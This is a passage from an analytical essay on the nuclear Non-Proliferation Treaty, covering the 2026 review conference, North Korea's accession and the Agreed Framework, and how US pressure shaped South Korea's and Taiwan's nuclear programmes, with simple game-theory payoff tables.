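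The disarmament section had by then lost most of its content. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had removed or weakened since the first draft, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Negotiators also removed a call for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The other members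 saved a passage urging the five to ratify the CTBT.

How much this weakens the grand-bargain account depends on what the non-nuclear states would have accepted. Many were unhappy with the final draft, which asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue," but the talks broke down over Iran. The previous two failures were over a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, in 2015, and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, in 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees each of the three as a deadlock over a single regional issue. Chatham House cautions that other disputes were close to breaking out and might have blocked the text anyway.

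Disputes over disarmament and the stalled test ban helped prevent a final declaration at the 1990 review conference, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, but the following decade was one of the treaty's best for gaining new members.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 meeting that the nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their obligations regardless. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues similarly that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, when each was meant to support the others. Both may be right about the future, but so far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and Iran, the one member now debating withdrawal, is doing so after two nuclear-armed states bombed it.

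### Neighbours' restraint

The regional quarrels suggest that neighbours' restraint was probably the benefit that mattered most to governments with something to give up. In Verdier's example, a state loses 10 when its neighbour alone gets the bomb, while the largest reward anyone needs to offer it is 6, so a neighbour's promise to abstain is worth more than the reward. But whatever the neighbour does, the state in his model still does better by building, so it would accept the neighbour's restraint and build anyway.

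Many governments probably did not see it that way. Suppose a state wants nuclear weapons mainly so as not to be left without them, and would gain only 2 in influence, instead of 10, from being the only one to have them. Building still costs 4. Its results are then:

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −10 |
| **State builds** | −2 | −4 |

Now the state should abstain if its neighbour abstains and build if its neighbour builds. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Nobody has to bribe or threaten the state into abstaining, but it has to be confident enough that its neighbour will abstain too. With these numbers, it should abstain if it thinks the chance of that is at least 75 per cent.

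A treaty with inspections is well suited to raising a government's confidence that its neighbours will not build nuclear weapons, and a reactor deal cannot do that. Concern about neighbours also helps explain when states joined, because a government with this concern would wait to see what its neighbour did.

Sweden is the usual example. In 1963 Prime Minister Erlander told the Americans that Sweden's decision on the bomb would depend on West Germany's. He also said he hoped the great powers would agree to end nuclear tests and stop more countries from getting the bomb, which would "spare the Government from facing this issue." He was describing both an assurance problem and a domestic one, since Swedes disagreed about the bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 1963 the United States was proposing a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles,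 whose multinational crews would include West Germans.

The dates fit the remark only loosely. Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968, more than a year before West Germany did. It ratified in January 1970, after West Germany had signed but five years before West Germany ratified. Either a German signature was assurance enough, or Swedish leaders had lost interest in the bomb for other reasons and no longer needed the condition. Verdier dates the end of Sweden's weapons programme to 1972, two years after ratification, so the government may have been slow to act on whatever assurance it had.

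Other rivals fit this pattern better. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and joined the NPT in 1995 and 1998. They had already reassured each other before they joined, so the treaty confirmed their restraint more than it caused it. Pakistan offered for years to sign if India would, which committed it to little as long as India refused. Egypt waited over twelve years for Israel to join, then ratified even though Israel had not.

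The members' behaviour in 2026 is also easier to understand in these terms, since several governments wanted the conference to address a neighbouring country. Flatoff and Kimball report that Japan and South Korea were very unhappy when negotiators dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently to satisfy Russia, and that the sharpest exchanges included some involving the Gulf Arab states and Iran.

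Yet the treaty could restrain only those neighbours that did not already have the bomb. Swedish planners had wanted one because of the Soviet Union, which would keep its arsenal whether or not Sweden joined. West Germany faced Soviet forces across a land border, and Japan had seen China test its first bomb in 1964. Promises from other non-nuclear states removed only a lesser danger, and both countries depended on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union and China.

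## North Korea's accession for Soviet reactors and the 1994 Agreed Framework

North Korea also depended on a nuclear-armed patron, the Soviet Union, but on the usual account it joined the treaty to get reactors. It acceded on 12 December 1985, and thirteen days later the Soviet Union agreed to build it a nuclear power station. Few accessions look so much like a trade for technology. The Soviets never built the station. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States promised North Korea two reactors in a deal that also kept the country in the treaty.

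### The Soviet offer

Kim Il Sung's government began asking for a nuclear power station in 1967, and Moscow refused for more than fifteen years. Szalontai and Radchenko trace the refusals through Hungarian and Russian archives in *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*. North Korea would not join the treaty, and in 1976 two of its diplomats claimed that it already had nuclear-tipped missiles. Soviet officials appealed to its interest in keeping its neighbours from building nuclear weapons, asking whether it would be better off if Japan built them. The argument had no effect, although North Korean leaders often warned of Japanese rearmament.

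Relations improved in 1984, when Moscow was diplomatically isolated, and in February 1985 a Soviet planning delegation settled most of the terms in Pyongyang. *Report, Embassy of Hungary in North Korea to the Hungarian Foreign Ministry* (1985), held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records the talks. Moscow would lend 2 billion dollars and North Korea would contribute the same amount. North Korea wanted to pay 2 per cent interest and the Soviets asked for 4 to 6, a difference of at least 40 million dollars a year on the full loan. North Korea wanted the station in five years, while Soviet experts expected to need ten to twelve. North Korea's premier said the project mattered politically as well as economically, partly because South Korea already had a nuclear power station.

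These terms predate the accession by ten months, so Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that joining was not a precondition for Moscow's change of heart. Moscow did not strictly tie reactors to membership elsewhere either. It promised Cuba two reactors in 1976 although Cuba refused to join, and turned Vietnam down in 1983, a year after it had joined. But the Soviets still pressed North Korea to accede. They expected criticism if they supplied a non-member that talked about wanting the bomb, and they hoped international agreements would restrain an ally they could not control.

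Other sources describe the exchange more explicitly. A CIA brief of 27 December 1985, one of the declassified American records in Wampler (2003), *North Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that the Soviet Union required North Korea to join the treaty in return for reactors. Radchenko (2015), in *Russia’s Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, writes that Moscow agreed to supply four reactors only if North Korea joined, though he cites a journalist's history for this and not a Soviet document.

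The two versions are compatible if Moscow offered the station first and attached the condition before signing. North Korea had already agreed in February to let the IAEA inspect the new station. Accession added a duty to accept safeguards on everything else, including a reactor the country was building for itself at Yongbyon. The station was probably only part of the reward. By Radchenko's figures, Soviet military aid rose from 321 million roubles in 1981–85 to 1,613 million in 1986–90.

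In spring 1988 the Soviet Union and North Korea were still arguing about where to build the reactors. North Korea wanted the first one running by 1993, and the Soviets blamed the North Koreans for the delay. Russia suspended the project in 1993. By then it had produced little beyond site surveys, and the 1.75 million dollar bill for them was unpaid.

### Six years without full inspections

North Korea should have had a safeguards agreement in force by June 1987. It missed that deadline and an eighteen-month extension. In May 1987 the CIA noted the delay but saw no sign of an active weapons programme. North Korea's home-built reactor had started up in 1986. It had an electrical output of only 5 megawatts, but its design suited the production of weapons plutonium. It also ran on natural uranium, so North Korea could fuel it without foreign help. Around 1987 North Korea also began building a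 reprocessing plant.

North Korea said it would accept inspectors if they could also visit American bases in South Korea, where the United States kept nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow rejected this condition. In September 1991 Georgii Kunadze, a Russian deputy foreign minister, told the North Korean ambassador that further delay could end work on the power station, deliveries of MiG-29 fighters and eventually fuel supplies. A week later President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons from bases around the world. According to the National Security Archive (2017), this gave American officials a basis to seek a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in both Koreas. The two Koreas agreed to one in December, and the United States and South Korea cancelled their annual Team Spirit military exercise. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement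 on 30 January 1992.

Radchenko credits the American and South Korean concessions more than the Russian threats. The North Korean ambassador had told Kunadze that his government would move towards signing if international pressure stopped, and that it wanted an American pledge not to use nuclear weapons against it. This is some evidence for Radchenko's view, but a government giving in to threats would also prefer to explain its decision that way, and the threats and concessions came too close together for their timing to show which mattered more.

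The agreement entered into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. The following month North Korea declared its nuclear plants, including two much larger unfinished reactors. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, estimates that the smaller of the two, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

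North Korea also showed the inspectors a little under 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Reprocessing leaves liquid waste, and both the plutonium and the waste carry traces of how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Traces from the same batch should match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the waste nor the declared history of the fuel. Fischer writes that the samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

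To find out, the IAEA wanted samples from two sites where it believed North Korea stored waste. North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the IAEA had used American satellite intelligence. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general formally requested a special inspection, the agency's first attempt to use this power at an undeclared site. On 12 March, just after the United States and South Korea had resumed their Team Spirit military exercise, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing American nuclear threats and the agency's bias.

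On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it after talks with the United States. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), it then claimed a "unique NPT status" that obliged it to accept only limited inspections. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from the small reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA cut off all technical assistance except medical assistance, and North Korea left the agency three days later. When the United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal.

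### The Agreed Framework, term by term

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. The United States organised the payments through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which it founded with South Korea and Japan in 1995.

| Commitment | Due | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors, fuel plant and reprocessing plant | At once | Frozen until December 2002 |
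| United States arranges 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | Until the first new reactor is finished, with smaller shipments at the start | Suspended from December 2002 |
| United States arranges two light-water reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in all | Target of 2003 | Concrete poured for the first in August 2002 |
| Both sides ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations | In stages | Some restrictions eased, no diplomatic relations |
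| North Korea complies fully with safeguards | Before key nuclear parts arrive | No agreement on how to begin |
| North Korea dismantles the frozen plants | When the new reactors are finished | Not reached |

The United States also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of its nuclear weapons, and North Korea promised to remain in the treaty.

Light-water reactors use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry off heat. They were meant to replace the frozen plants because their plutonium is harder to use in weapons and they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad. The order of the steps protected both sides by letting either stop if the other did, but it left the two largest concessions, the reactors and the dismantling, until last.

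Supporters argued that the deal did not rely on trust. Critics objected that North Korea was getting modern reactors for stopping something it had already promised not to do, and that other countries would copy it. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, written six months after the signing, added that the Clinton administration had conceded that North Korea might already have one or two bombs.

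The price of North Korea's cooperation had risen since 1985. Moscow had offered a loan at interest, while Washington arranged free oil and reactors worth about 4 billion dollars, paid for mostly by South Korea. The supply agreement of December 1995, summarized by the US Information Agency (USIA 1995), let North Korea repay the cost of the reactors over twenty years without interest. Bas and Coe would expect a late deal to cost more.

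The reactors were years behind schedule, and inspections were likely to be late too. The IAEA estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration. KEDO planned to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, so the checks had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to finish in time. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea refused to discuss them. The two sides would probably have clashed over who had to move first even without the dispute that broke the deal.

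### Collapse, withdrawal and the first test

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to an American envoy, James Kelly, that they had a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. KEDO's board suspended oil deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea said it would lift the freeze because the deliveries had stopped. It began cutting the IAEA's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

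North Korea said one day's notice was enough to withdraw, because it had used up the rest of the required three months in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. Governments that disagree argue that a suspended notice lapses, so North Korea had to give the full three months' notice again.

In Beijing in April 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that they had nuclear weapons. KEDO halted construction of the reactors that December and abandoned the project on 31 May 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

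### Whether the inducements worked

One reading is that North Korea joined the treaty to get Soviet reactors without intending to give up nuclear weapons. It started building its own reactor in 1979, six years before it joined, and Hungarian diplomats concluded that year that it was secretly planning a bomb. It began the reprocessing plant after it joined. The Nautilus Institute's *The Kims’ Obsession* traces North Korea's interest in nuclear weapons back to a conversation with the Soviet ambassador in August 1962. However, Woo's *The Peaceful Origins of North Korea’s Nuclear Programme* argues from North Korean publications and Soviet archives that economic needs mattered most in the programme's first twenty years. His evidence makes the later requests for power stations look more sincere, but it stops in 1965 and does not show that North Korea wanted nothing else.

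North Korea's membership was hollow, but without it the IAEA would have had no right to inspect the home-built plants in 1992 and would not have discovered the missing plutonium. The reward was the weakness, because North Korea had received no reactors and so had none to lose when inspectors caught it.

On a reading more favourable to inducements, the freeze worked for as long as the Americans paid for it. For eight years inspectors lived at Yongbyon and North Korea separated no plutonium there. If the reactor due in 1995 had opened on time and run as Fischer expected, it would have produced enough plutonium for 35 to 70 warheads in seven years. North Korea has never finished it. The main evidence against this reading is the enrichment programme, which North Korea was apparently pursuing while the oil was still arriving. This suggests the payments halted the activities inspectors could see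 but did not end North Korea's nuclear ambitions.

Cutting off the oil may have been a mistake. North Korea's enrichment program was years from producing enough uranium for a bomb, but ending the freeze let it immediately use the spent fuel it had unloaded in 1994, and its first nuclear test used plutonium.

Joel Wit's history *Fallout* (2025) is the fullest recent account of the American side. Wit helped negotiate the Framework and ran its implementation at the State Department. According to Sino-NK's *North Korea's Place on the Chessboard* (2026), he argues that no American administration found a coherent and consistent strategy. CISAC's *How America Failed to Disarm North Korea* reports that he holds Barack Obama and Donald Trump most responsible, which suggests he thinks a deal was still possible after the 2006 test. Robert Gallucci, who signed the Framework for the United States, reviewed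 the book (Gallucci 2025, *Fallout*). Both men know the negotiations first-hand and have a stake in the view that the deal could have lasted.

38 North's review *The Incoherence of the Policymakers* (2025) notes that China, Russia and the American allies play only minor parts in Wit's account. Radchenko centres his account on Russia and blames the loss of Soviet protection for much of what went wrong. When the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990, North Korea's foreign minister told his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Moscow had broken their 1961 alliance treaty and that North Korea would seek its own deterrent and leave the NPT. South Korea lent Moscow about $3 billion the following year. In November 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said in Seoul that Russia would no longer defend North Korea in a war, and four months later North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw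 from the NPT.

Russia had little left to withhold by April 1993, when it suspended nuclear cooperation with North Korea. Its foreign ministry put the lost sales at $185,000 for reactor fuel and $15,000 for servicing a cyclotron, a machine used in physics research.

The loss of Soviet support fits the timing of North Korea's move to withdraw from the treaty better than the timing of its weapons programme. North Korea had its reactor running and its reprocessing plant under construction while the Soviet Union was still sending it large quantities of arms. It also came closest to compliance in early 1992, just after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Losing its patron may therefore explain why North Korea kept the weapons option under pressure, but not why it developed that option in the first place. Radchenko allows that Kim might have pursued the bomb whatever Russia did.

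Russia has since become North Korea's patron again, under a 2024 partnership treaty. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea’s Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) reports estimates of more than 50 North Korean warheads, and NCNK's *Comprehensive But Not Limitless* puts the number at about 100, most of them developed before the two countries grew close again. Radchenko would not expect renewed Russian protection to persuade North Korea to disarm, since he thinks it would now demand far more to give up its weapons than it once asked for not building them.

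## Security guarantees and alliance threats, with South Korea and Taiwan

Radchenko's explanation of North Korea assumes, as many scholars do, that a state with a nuclear-armed patron has less need for its own bomb. If that is right, American alliances prevented much of the proliferation that people credit the treaty with preventing. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had dangerous neighbours and some prospect of building nuclear weapons, and all four were American clients that joined the treaty. Scholars disagree about whether the United States restrained such clients by making them feel safe, by threatening to abandon them, or by exploiting their need for its money and technology.

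### Protection in place of a bomb

Reassurance is the simplest explanation. A client that can rely on its patron's nuclear weapons gains little by paying for its own. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found statistically that states with a guarantee were less likely to seek the bomb. But *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) cites a study in which protected states were about as likely as unprotected ones to have a weapons programme, though they took it less far. Another study found only weak correlations between alliances and several measures of proliferation.

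Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, class South Korea as a close American ally and Taiwan as a loose one. They expect a client to see little benefit in a bomb when its patron shares all its serious threats and can deal with them. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, objects that West Germany wanted nuclear weapons even though it met this condition. Its only serious threat was the Soviet Union, and it had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American soldiers and American nuclear weapons on its territory.

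Lanoszka thinks clients judge a security guarantee mainly by the patron's conventional troops. A patron might not risk its own cities to keep a nuclear promise, but soldiers on the spot can delay an invasion, and their deaths would make it hard for the patron to stay out. When the French general Ferdinand Foch was asked before the First World War how many British soldiers France needed, he said one would be enough, and that the French would make sure he was killed. Lanoszka therefore predicts that a client will start to want its own bomb when its patron makes large troop cuts without consulting it.

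### The threat to leave

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) starts with the 12 of 27 American clients that, by his count, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite US protection. Protection was often not enough to prevent this, but the figure does not show that it had no effect, because patrons mostly protect states in danger, which are also the most likely to want a bomb.

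Gerzhoy argues that an insecure client wants both a security guarantee and the bomb, because no client can be sure that its patron will still defend it in twenty years. To stop the client from building the bomb, the patron has to threaten to withdraw its protection if the client goes ahead, and promise to continue or increase that protection if it does not. He expects this to work when the client depends heavily on the patron for its defence, and his evidence comes from West Germany between 1954 and 1969.

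Lanoszka replies that threatening to abandon clients to stop them from seeking a bomb is paradoxical. If fear of abandonment makes clients want a bomb, the threat should make them want it more.

A small example shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a client left alone without a bomb loses 10, a client left alone with a bomb loses 4, and a protected client loses nothing. Building costs 2. The client's expected results then depend on how likely it thinks its patron is to leave anyway:

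| Chance that the patron leaves anyway | Client renounces | Client builds, patron has made no threat | Client builds, patron carries out a threat to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | −2.8 | −6 |
| 40% | −4 | −3.6 | −6 |
| 70% | −7 | −4.8 | −6 |

At 20 per cent the client renounces nuclear weapons without any threat, so reassurance is enough. At 40 per cent it builds them unless the patron threatens to leave, which is the situation Gerzhoy has in mind. At 70 per cent it builds them regardless of the patron's threats, because it expects to lose its protection anyway.

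The threat can also raise the client's estimate of how likely its patron is to leave. A client that put the chance at 40 per cent may decide it is really 70, and then the threat no longer restrains it. In Gerzhoy's account, the patron tries to prevent this by also promising protection, so the dispute comes down to whether a client will believe that promise from a government that has just threatened to withdraw.

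Lanoszka also has practical objections. The United States can end a treaty alliance only through a long process involving Congress, other allies would start to fear for their own security, and an enemy might see a chance to attack. He thinks a patron does better to use the client's economic and technological dependence. In the example, a penalty on trade or reactor fuel worth slightly more than 0.4 would make the client at 40 per cent renounce, and one worth slightly more than 2.2 would do the same at 70 per cent. Neither requires the patron to threaten to leave. Even so, Lanoszka thinks preventing a weapons programme is much easier than ending one.

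### Inhibition and sanctions

Francis Gavin treats all these levers as parts of one policy, which he calls "strategies of inhibition". He argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a goal of American grand strategy in its own right, alongside containing communism and promoting open markets. In his view the United States pursued it through alliances, arms control treaties and even its own nuclear build-up, with little regard to what kind of government wanted the bomb.

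*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) presents several historians' reservations. Leopoldo Nuti thinks Cold War needs prevailed when they conflicted with non-proliferation. Hal Brands gives the example of Pakistan, about which Jimmy Carter's defence secretary said Washington would set its objections aside "for the time being". Brands also wonders how much exposed allies such as South Korea were restrained by the American security guarantee and how much by American troops.

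Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring states from ever starting a programme. His book *Stopping the Bomb* argues that this works only if the threat is credible and the target depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. The states that do start a programme are therefore mainly those that do not depend on the United States or do not expect it to act.

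The reviewers in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly accept Miller's claim about sanctions. Julia Macdonald adds that suppliers tightened their export rules in the same years, which makes the effect of sanctions hard to isolate. Andrew Coe doubts Miller's further claim that inducements work less well. Like Verdier, he treats inducements and sanctions as mirror images, so he expects them to work under similar conditions.

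South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes before American sanctions were credible, by Miller's reckoning. Because both depended on the United States for defence, trade and nuclear technology at the same time, their cases are useful for testing whether pressure works, but they make it hard to tell which kind does.

### Why South Korea started

In the late 1960s South Korea had an alliance treaty with the United States, which kept more than 50,000 soldiers and tactical nuclear weapons in the country. About 50,000 South Korean soldiers were fighting beside the Americans in Vietnam, and President Park Chung-hee apparently assumed that Washington would not cut its forces in Korea while those soldiers were there. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon told him that the United States would not reduce its commitments. The following March Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American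 infantry divisions, about 20,000 soldiers. Park called this a "profound shock". In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew announced in Seoul that all American troops would be gone within five years.

That month Park's government set up two agencies to work on new weapons and study a nuclear option, and the weapons programme, Project 890, began in 1972. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed about the same, which supports Lanoszka's view that clients focus more on troops than on warheads.

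North Korea had given Park reasons to want a bomb before the troop cut. Its commandos tried to kill him in January 1968, and President Lyndon Johnson's envoy refused to promise automatic retaliation if it happened again. Park did not start a nuclear programme then, but the refusal probably made the later withdrawal look worse to him. How much each event mattered is uncertain, because Park's records may not survive. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American documents, cites Se Young Jang, who considers Nixon's withdrawal a major catalyst for the programme.

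### A Canadian reactor and the 1975 ratification

South Korea took nearly seven years to ratify the treaty after signing it. In July 1974 a foreign ministry official told the American embassy that the defence ministry and the Korean intelligence agency opposed ratification.

Over the following months, American officials worked out what Park was doing. In November a special report for Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. By early March 1975 the National Security Council (1975) had concluded that South Korea was in the initial stages of a weapons programme.

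Park had by then decided to ratify, mainly, it seems, because South Korea wanted to buy two power reactors from Canada. The Canadian government, criticized since India's nuclear test for careless exports, had made ratification a condition of the sale. A Canadian diplomat told the American embassy that Park had agreed "largely because of Canadian pressure". South Korea ratified in April, the month North Vietnamese forces took Saigon, when American guarantees in Asia looked especially weak.

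The Canadians had a reason to exaggerate their influence, and the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had also been urging ratification. Burr is more cautious and credits Canadian pressure only in part. But the dates make it unlikely that the American threats scholars usually cite caused the ratification. Lanoszka writes that Washington "strong-armed" Seoul into ratifying, as part of a campaign that ran from 1974 to 1976, but the State Department was still planning how to confront Park about the weapons programme when he decided to ratify, and the harshest threats came after ratification.

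Canada offered South Korea no military protection, and South Korea did not yet have the reactors, so the condition on the sale was an inducement. The case therefore fits Gibbons's argument, that suppliers used technology to bring states into the treaty, better than it fits any of the alliance theories.

Park may have thought he was giving up little by ratifying. Burr suggests Park might have expected to get close to a bomb in secret while remaining a member. He had already arranged to buy the French reprocessing plant, which the treaty allowed under inspection.

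### Cancelling the French plant

The Americans demanded that South Korea give up the plant, which was more than the treaty required. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* warned Kissinger that South Korea's neighbours would take the plant as proof of a weapons programme, and that North Korea would press its allies for one of its own.

France's representative at the IAEA said there was little money in such sales and that France would accept cancellation if the manufacturer recovered its costs. But on 8 September 1975, five months after South Korea ratified the treaty, its acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, refused to cancel. He said that the plant was for research and that Japan, which had still not ratified the treaty, was doing the same thing.

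In October the South Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll answered that a year of continuous operation would produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm called the point "devastating" and said that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

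The United States pressed South Korea to give up reprocessing and threatened to block export credit for a planned power reactor, Kori 2. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because its dependence on imported energy had risen from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent in little more than a decade, it was counting on nuclear power to meet growing demand, and the United States dominated the market for enriched uranium. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits Canada and France with helping to stop the sale. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford publicly named South Korea as a country where American pressure had stopped reprocessing.

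Scholars disagree about whether the Americans also threatened the alliance. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that they threatened to break it. Lanoszka points out that the most sweeping accounts of the threat come from interviews held decades later, and he puts more trust in a note by the British ambassador in Seoul. According to the note, Sneider had orders to tell Park that the United States would end all economic assistance and withdraw its nuclear weapons from Korea.

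Even Lanoszka's version includes a threat to remove part of South Korea's protection. But Ford had promised Park in November 1974 that the troops would stay, and his administration blocked a Pentagon plan to restructure them. This combination of threat and reassurance is close to what Gerzhoy recommends. Lanoszka would expect the pressure over reactor finance to work, but the Americans applied both kinds of pressure at once, so we cannot tell from the outcome which one made Park give in. The programme was also young. South Korea had no plutonium and no plant to make it, so Park had built little that he would have to give up.

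### Carter's withdrawal plan

On 5 May 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea by 1982, beginning with a brigade of at least 6,000 soldiers in 1978. He also wanted officials to warn Park that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. This was like threatening the client in the example above when it already puts the chance of abandonment at 70 per cent.

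South Korean officials did become more anxious. The foreign minister told legislators that the country could decide for itself about the bomb if its security required it. In mid-1977 a nuclear scientist suggested to American officials that they give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was astonished, because South Korea had been under that umbrella for years. If well-placed people in Seoul did not know this, American promises reassured South Korea less than Washington assumed.

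The evidence that Park resumed weapons work is weaker. He told an adviser to develop the whole nuclear industry "without making much noise", and his government founded an institute for reprocessing research, but both steps date from late 1976, before Carter took office. In June 1978 the CIA reported only that researchers wanted to keep the option open. Carter eventually abandoned the troop withdrawal after objections from Congress, his own military and Asian allies. South Korea remained in the treaty, although its scientists broke safeguards rules in experiments in the early 1980s.

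### Taiwan ratified first and gave up its programme later

In June 1966 the American embassy in Taipei reported that President Chiang Kai-shek had overruled his vice minister of defence and ordered work on an atomic weapon. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, and Chiang also expected Washington to improve relations with Beijing. Lanoszka dates the weapons programme from 1967, so it was already under way when Taiwan ratified the treaty in January 1970.

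The National Security Archive describes American efforts in the late 1960s to keep Taiwan from acquiring the technology to make bomb material. These efforts concerned purchases, so they do not show that Washington forced Taiwan to ratify. Ratification also prevented little at first, because Taiwan's main potential source of plutonium, a research reactor bought from Canada in 1969, did not start up until 1973. In 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The agency concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a device but would probably stop short of doing so, for fear of losing American support.

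Most of the documented pressure came after that. The table follows Burr (2007), *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, with some details from Lanoszka.

| Date | What American officials learned | What Taiwan did under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was approaching European firms about a reprocessing plant | Said it had dropped the idea |
| September 1976 | It was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology | Promised to end all reprocessing activity |
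| Early 1977 | It was in touch with a Dutch firm, and inspectors had found an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond | Shut the reactor for over eight months, closed a plutonium laboratory and ended the Dutch deal |
| Summer 1978 | A military institute seemed to be working on uranium enrichment | Denied any intention of developing a nuclear device |
| January 1988 | It was building another laboratory that could separate plutonium | Dismantled the laboratory and closed the reactor |

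In March 1977 the United States made demands of Taiwan that went well beyond the treaty. Taiwan had to stop all work that could lead to weapons material, hand over its plutonium and avoid any activity that Washington judged useful for a bomb. The following year President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

Taiwan's repeated promises also create a problem for Miller's argument. He argues that Taiwanese officials did not know how severely Washington would punish them until August 1977, when a law took effect that cut off American aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology without accepting IAEA rules. Miller thinks they then stopped. Lanoszka answers that the enrichment work came to light within a year, and the new plutonium laboratory a decade later.

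Lanoszka thinks that American intelligence mattered more than sanctions. The CIA had recruited people inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment, and in January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its main research institute, disappeared with his family and revealed the institute's work. This view is partly compatible with Verdier's model, in which deterrence depends on both detection and penalties.

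Lanoszka also doubts that other countries learned to fear sanctions from the two campaigns, since Washington conducted them quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, likewise calls the Taiwanese campaign mostly secret. But in August 1976 the *Washington Post* reported that Taiwan was reprocessing fuel, the Senate held open hearings that autumn, and Ford named Taiwan and South Korea in his October speech. A government considering a bomb in 1977 could have learned that the United States was willing to act against its own clients, though not exactly what it had threatened.

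Taiwan's case also fits awkwardly with Gavin's claim that non-proliferation was a separate goal, because Washington wanted Taiwan's restraint partly to protect its relations with Beijing. Burr writes that the Nixon administration gave proliferation a low priority before India's test but watched Taiwan closely, because a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered Nixon's opening to China.

That opening made it impossible for Washington to offer the promise that Gerzhoy considers essential. In February 1977 the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, expected his government to break relations with Taiwan, and he warned that Taiwan's nuclear decisions would probably depend on how secure it felt. Taiwan gave in that spring anyway. The United States recognised Beijing on 1 January 1979 and let the defence treaty expire a year later.

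By then, Taiwan's treaty membership also depended on Washington. The United Nations had given Taiwan's seat to Beijing in 1971, and inspections continued under an arrangement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. In late 1978 American officials were negotiating a confidential assurance that Taiwan still considered itself bound by the NPT.

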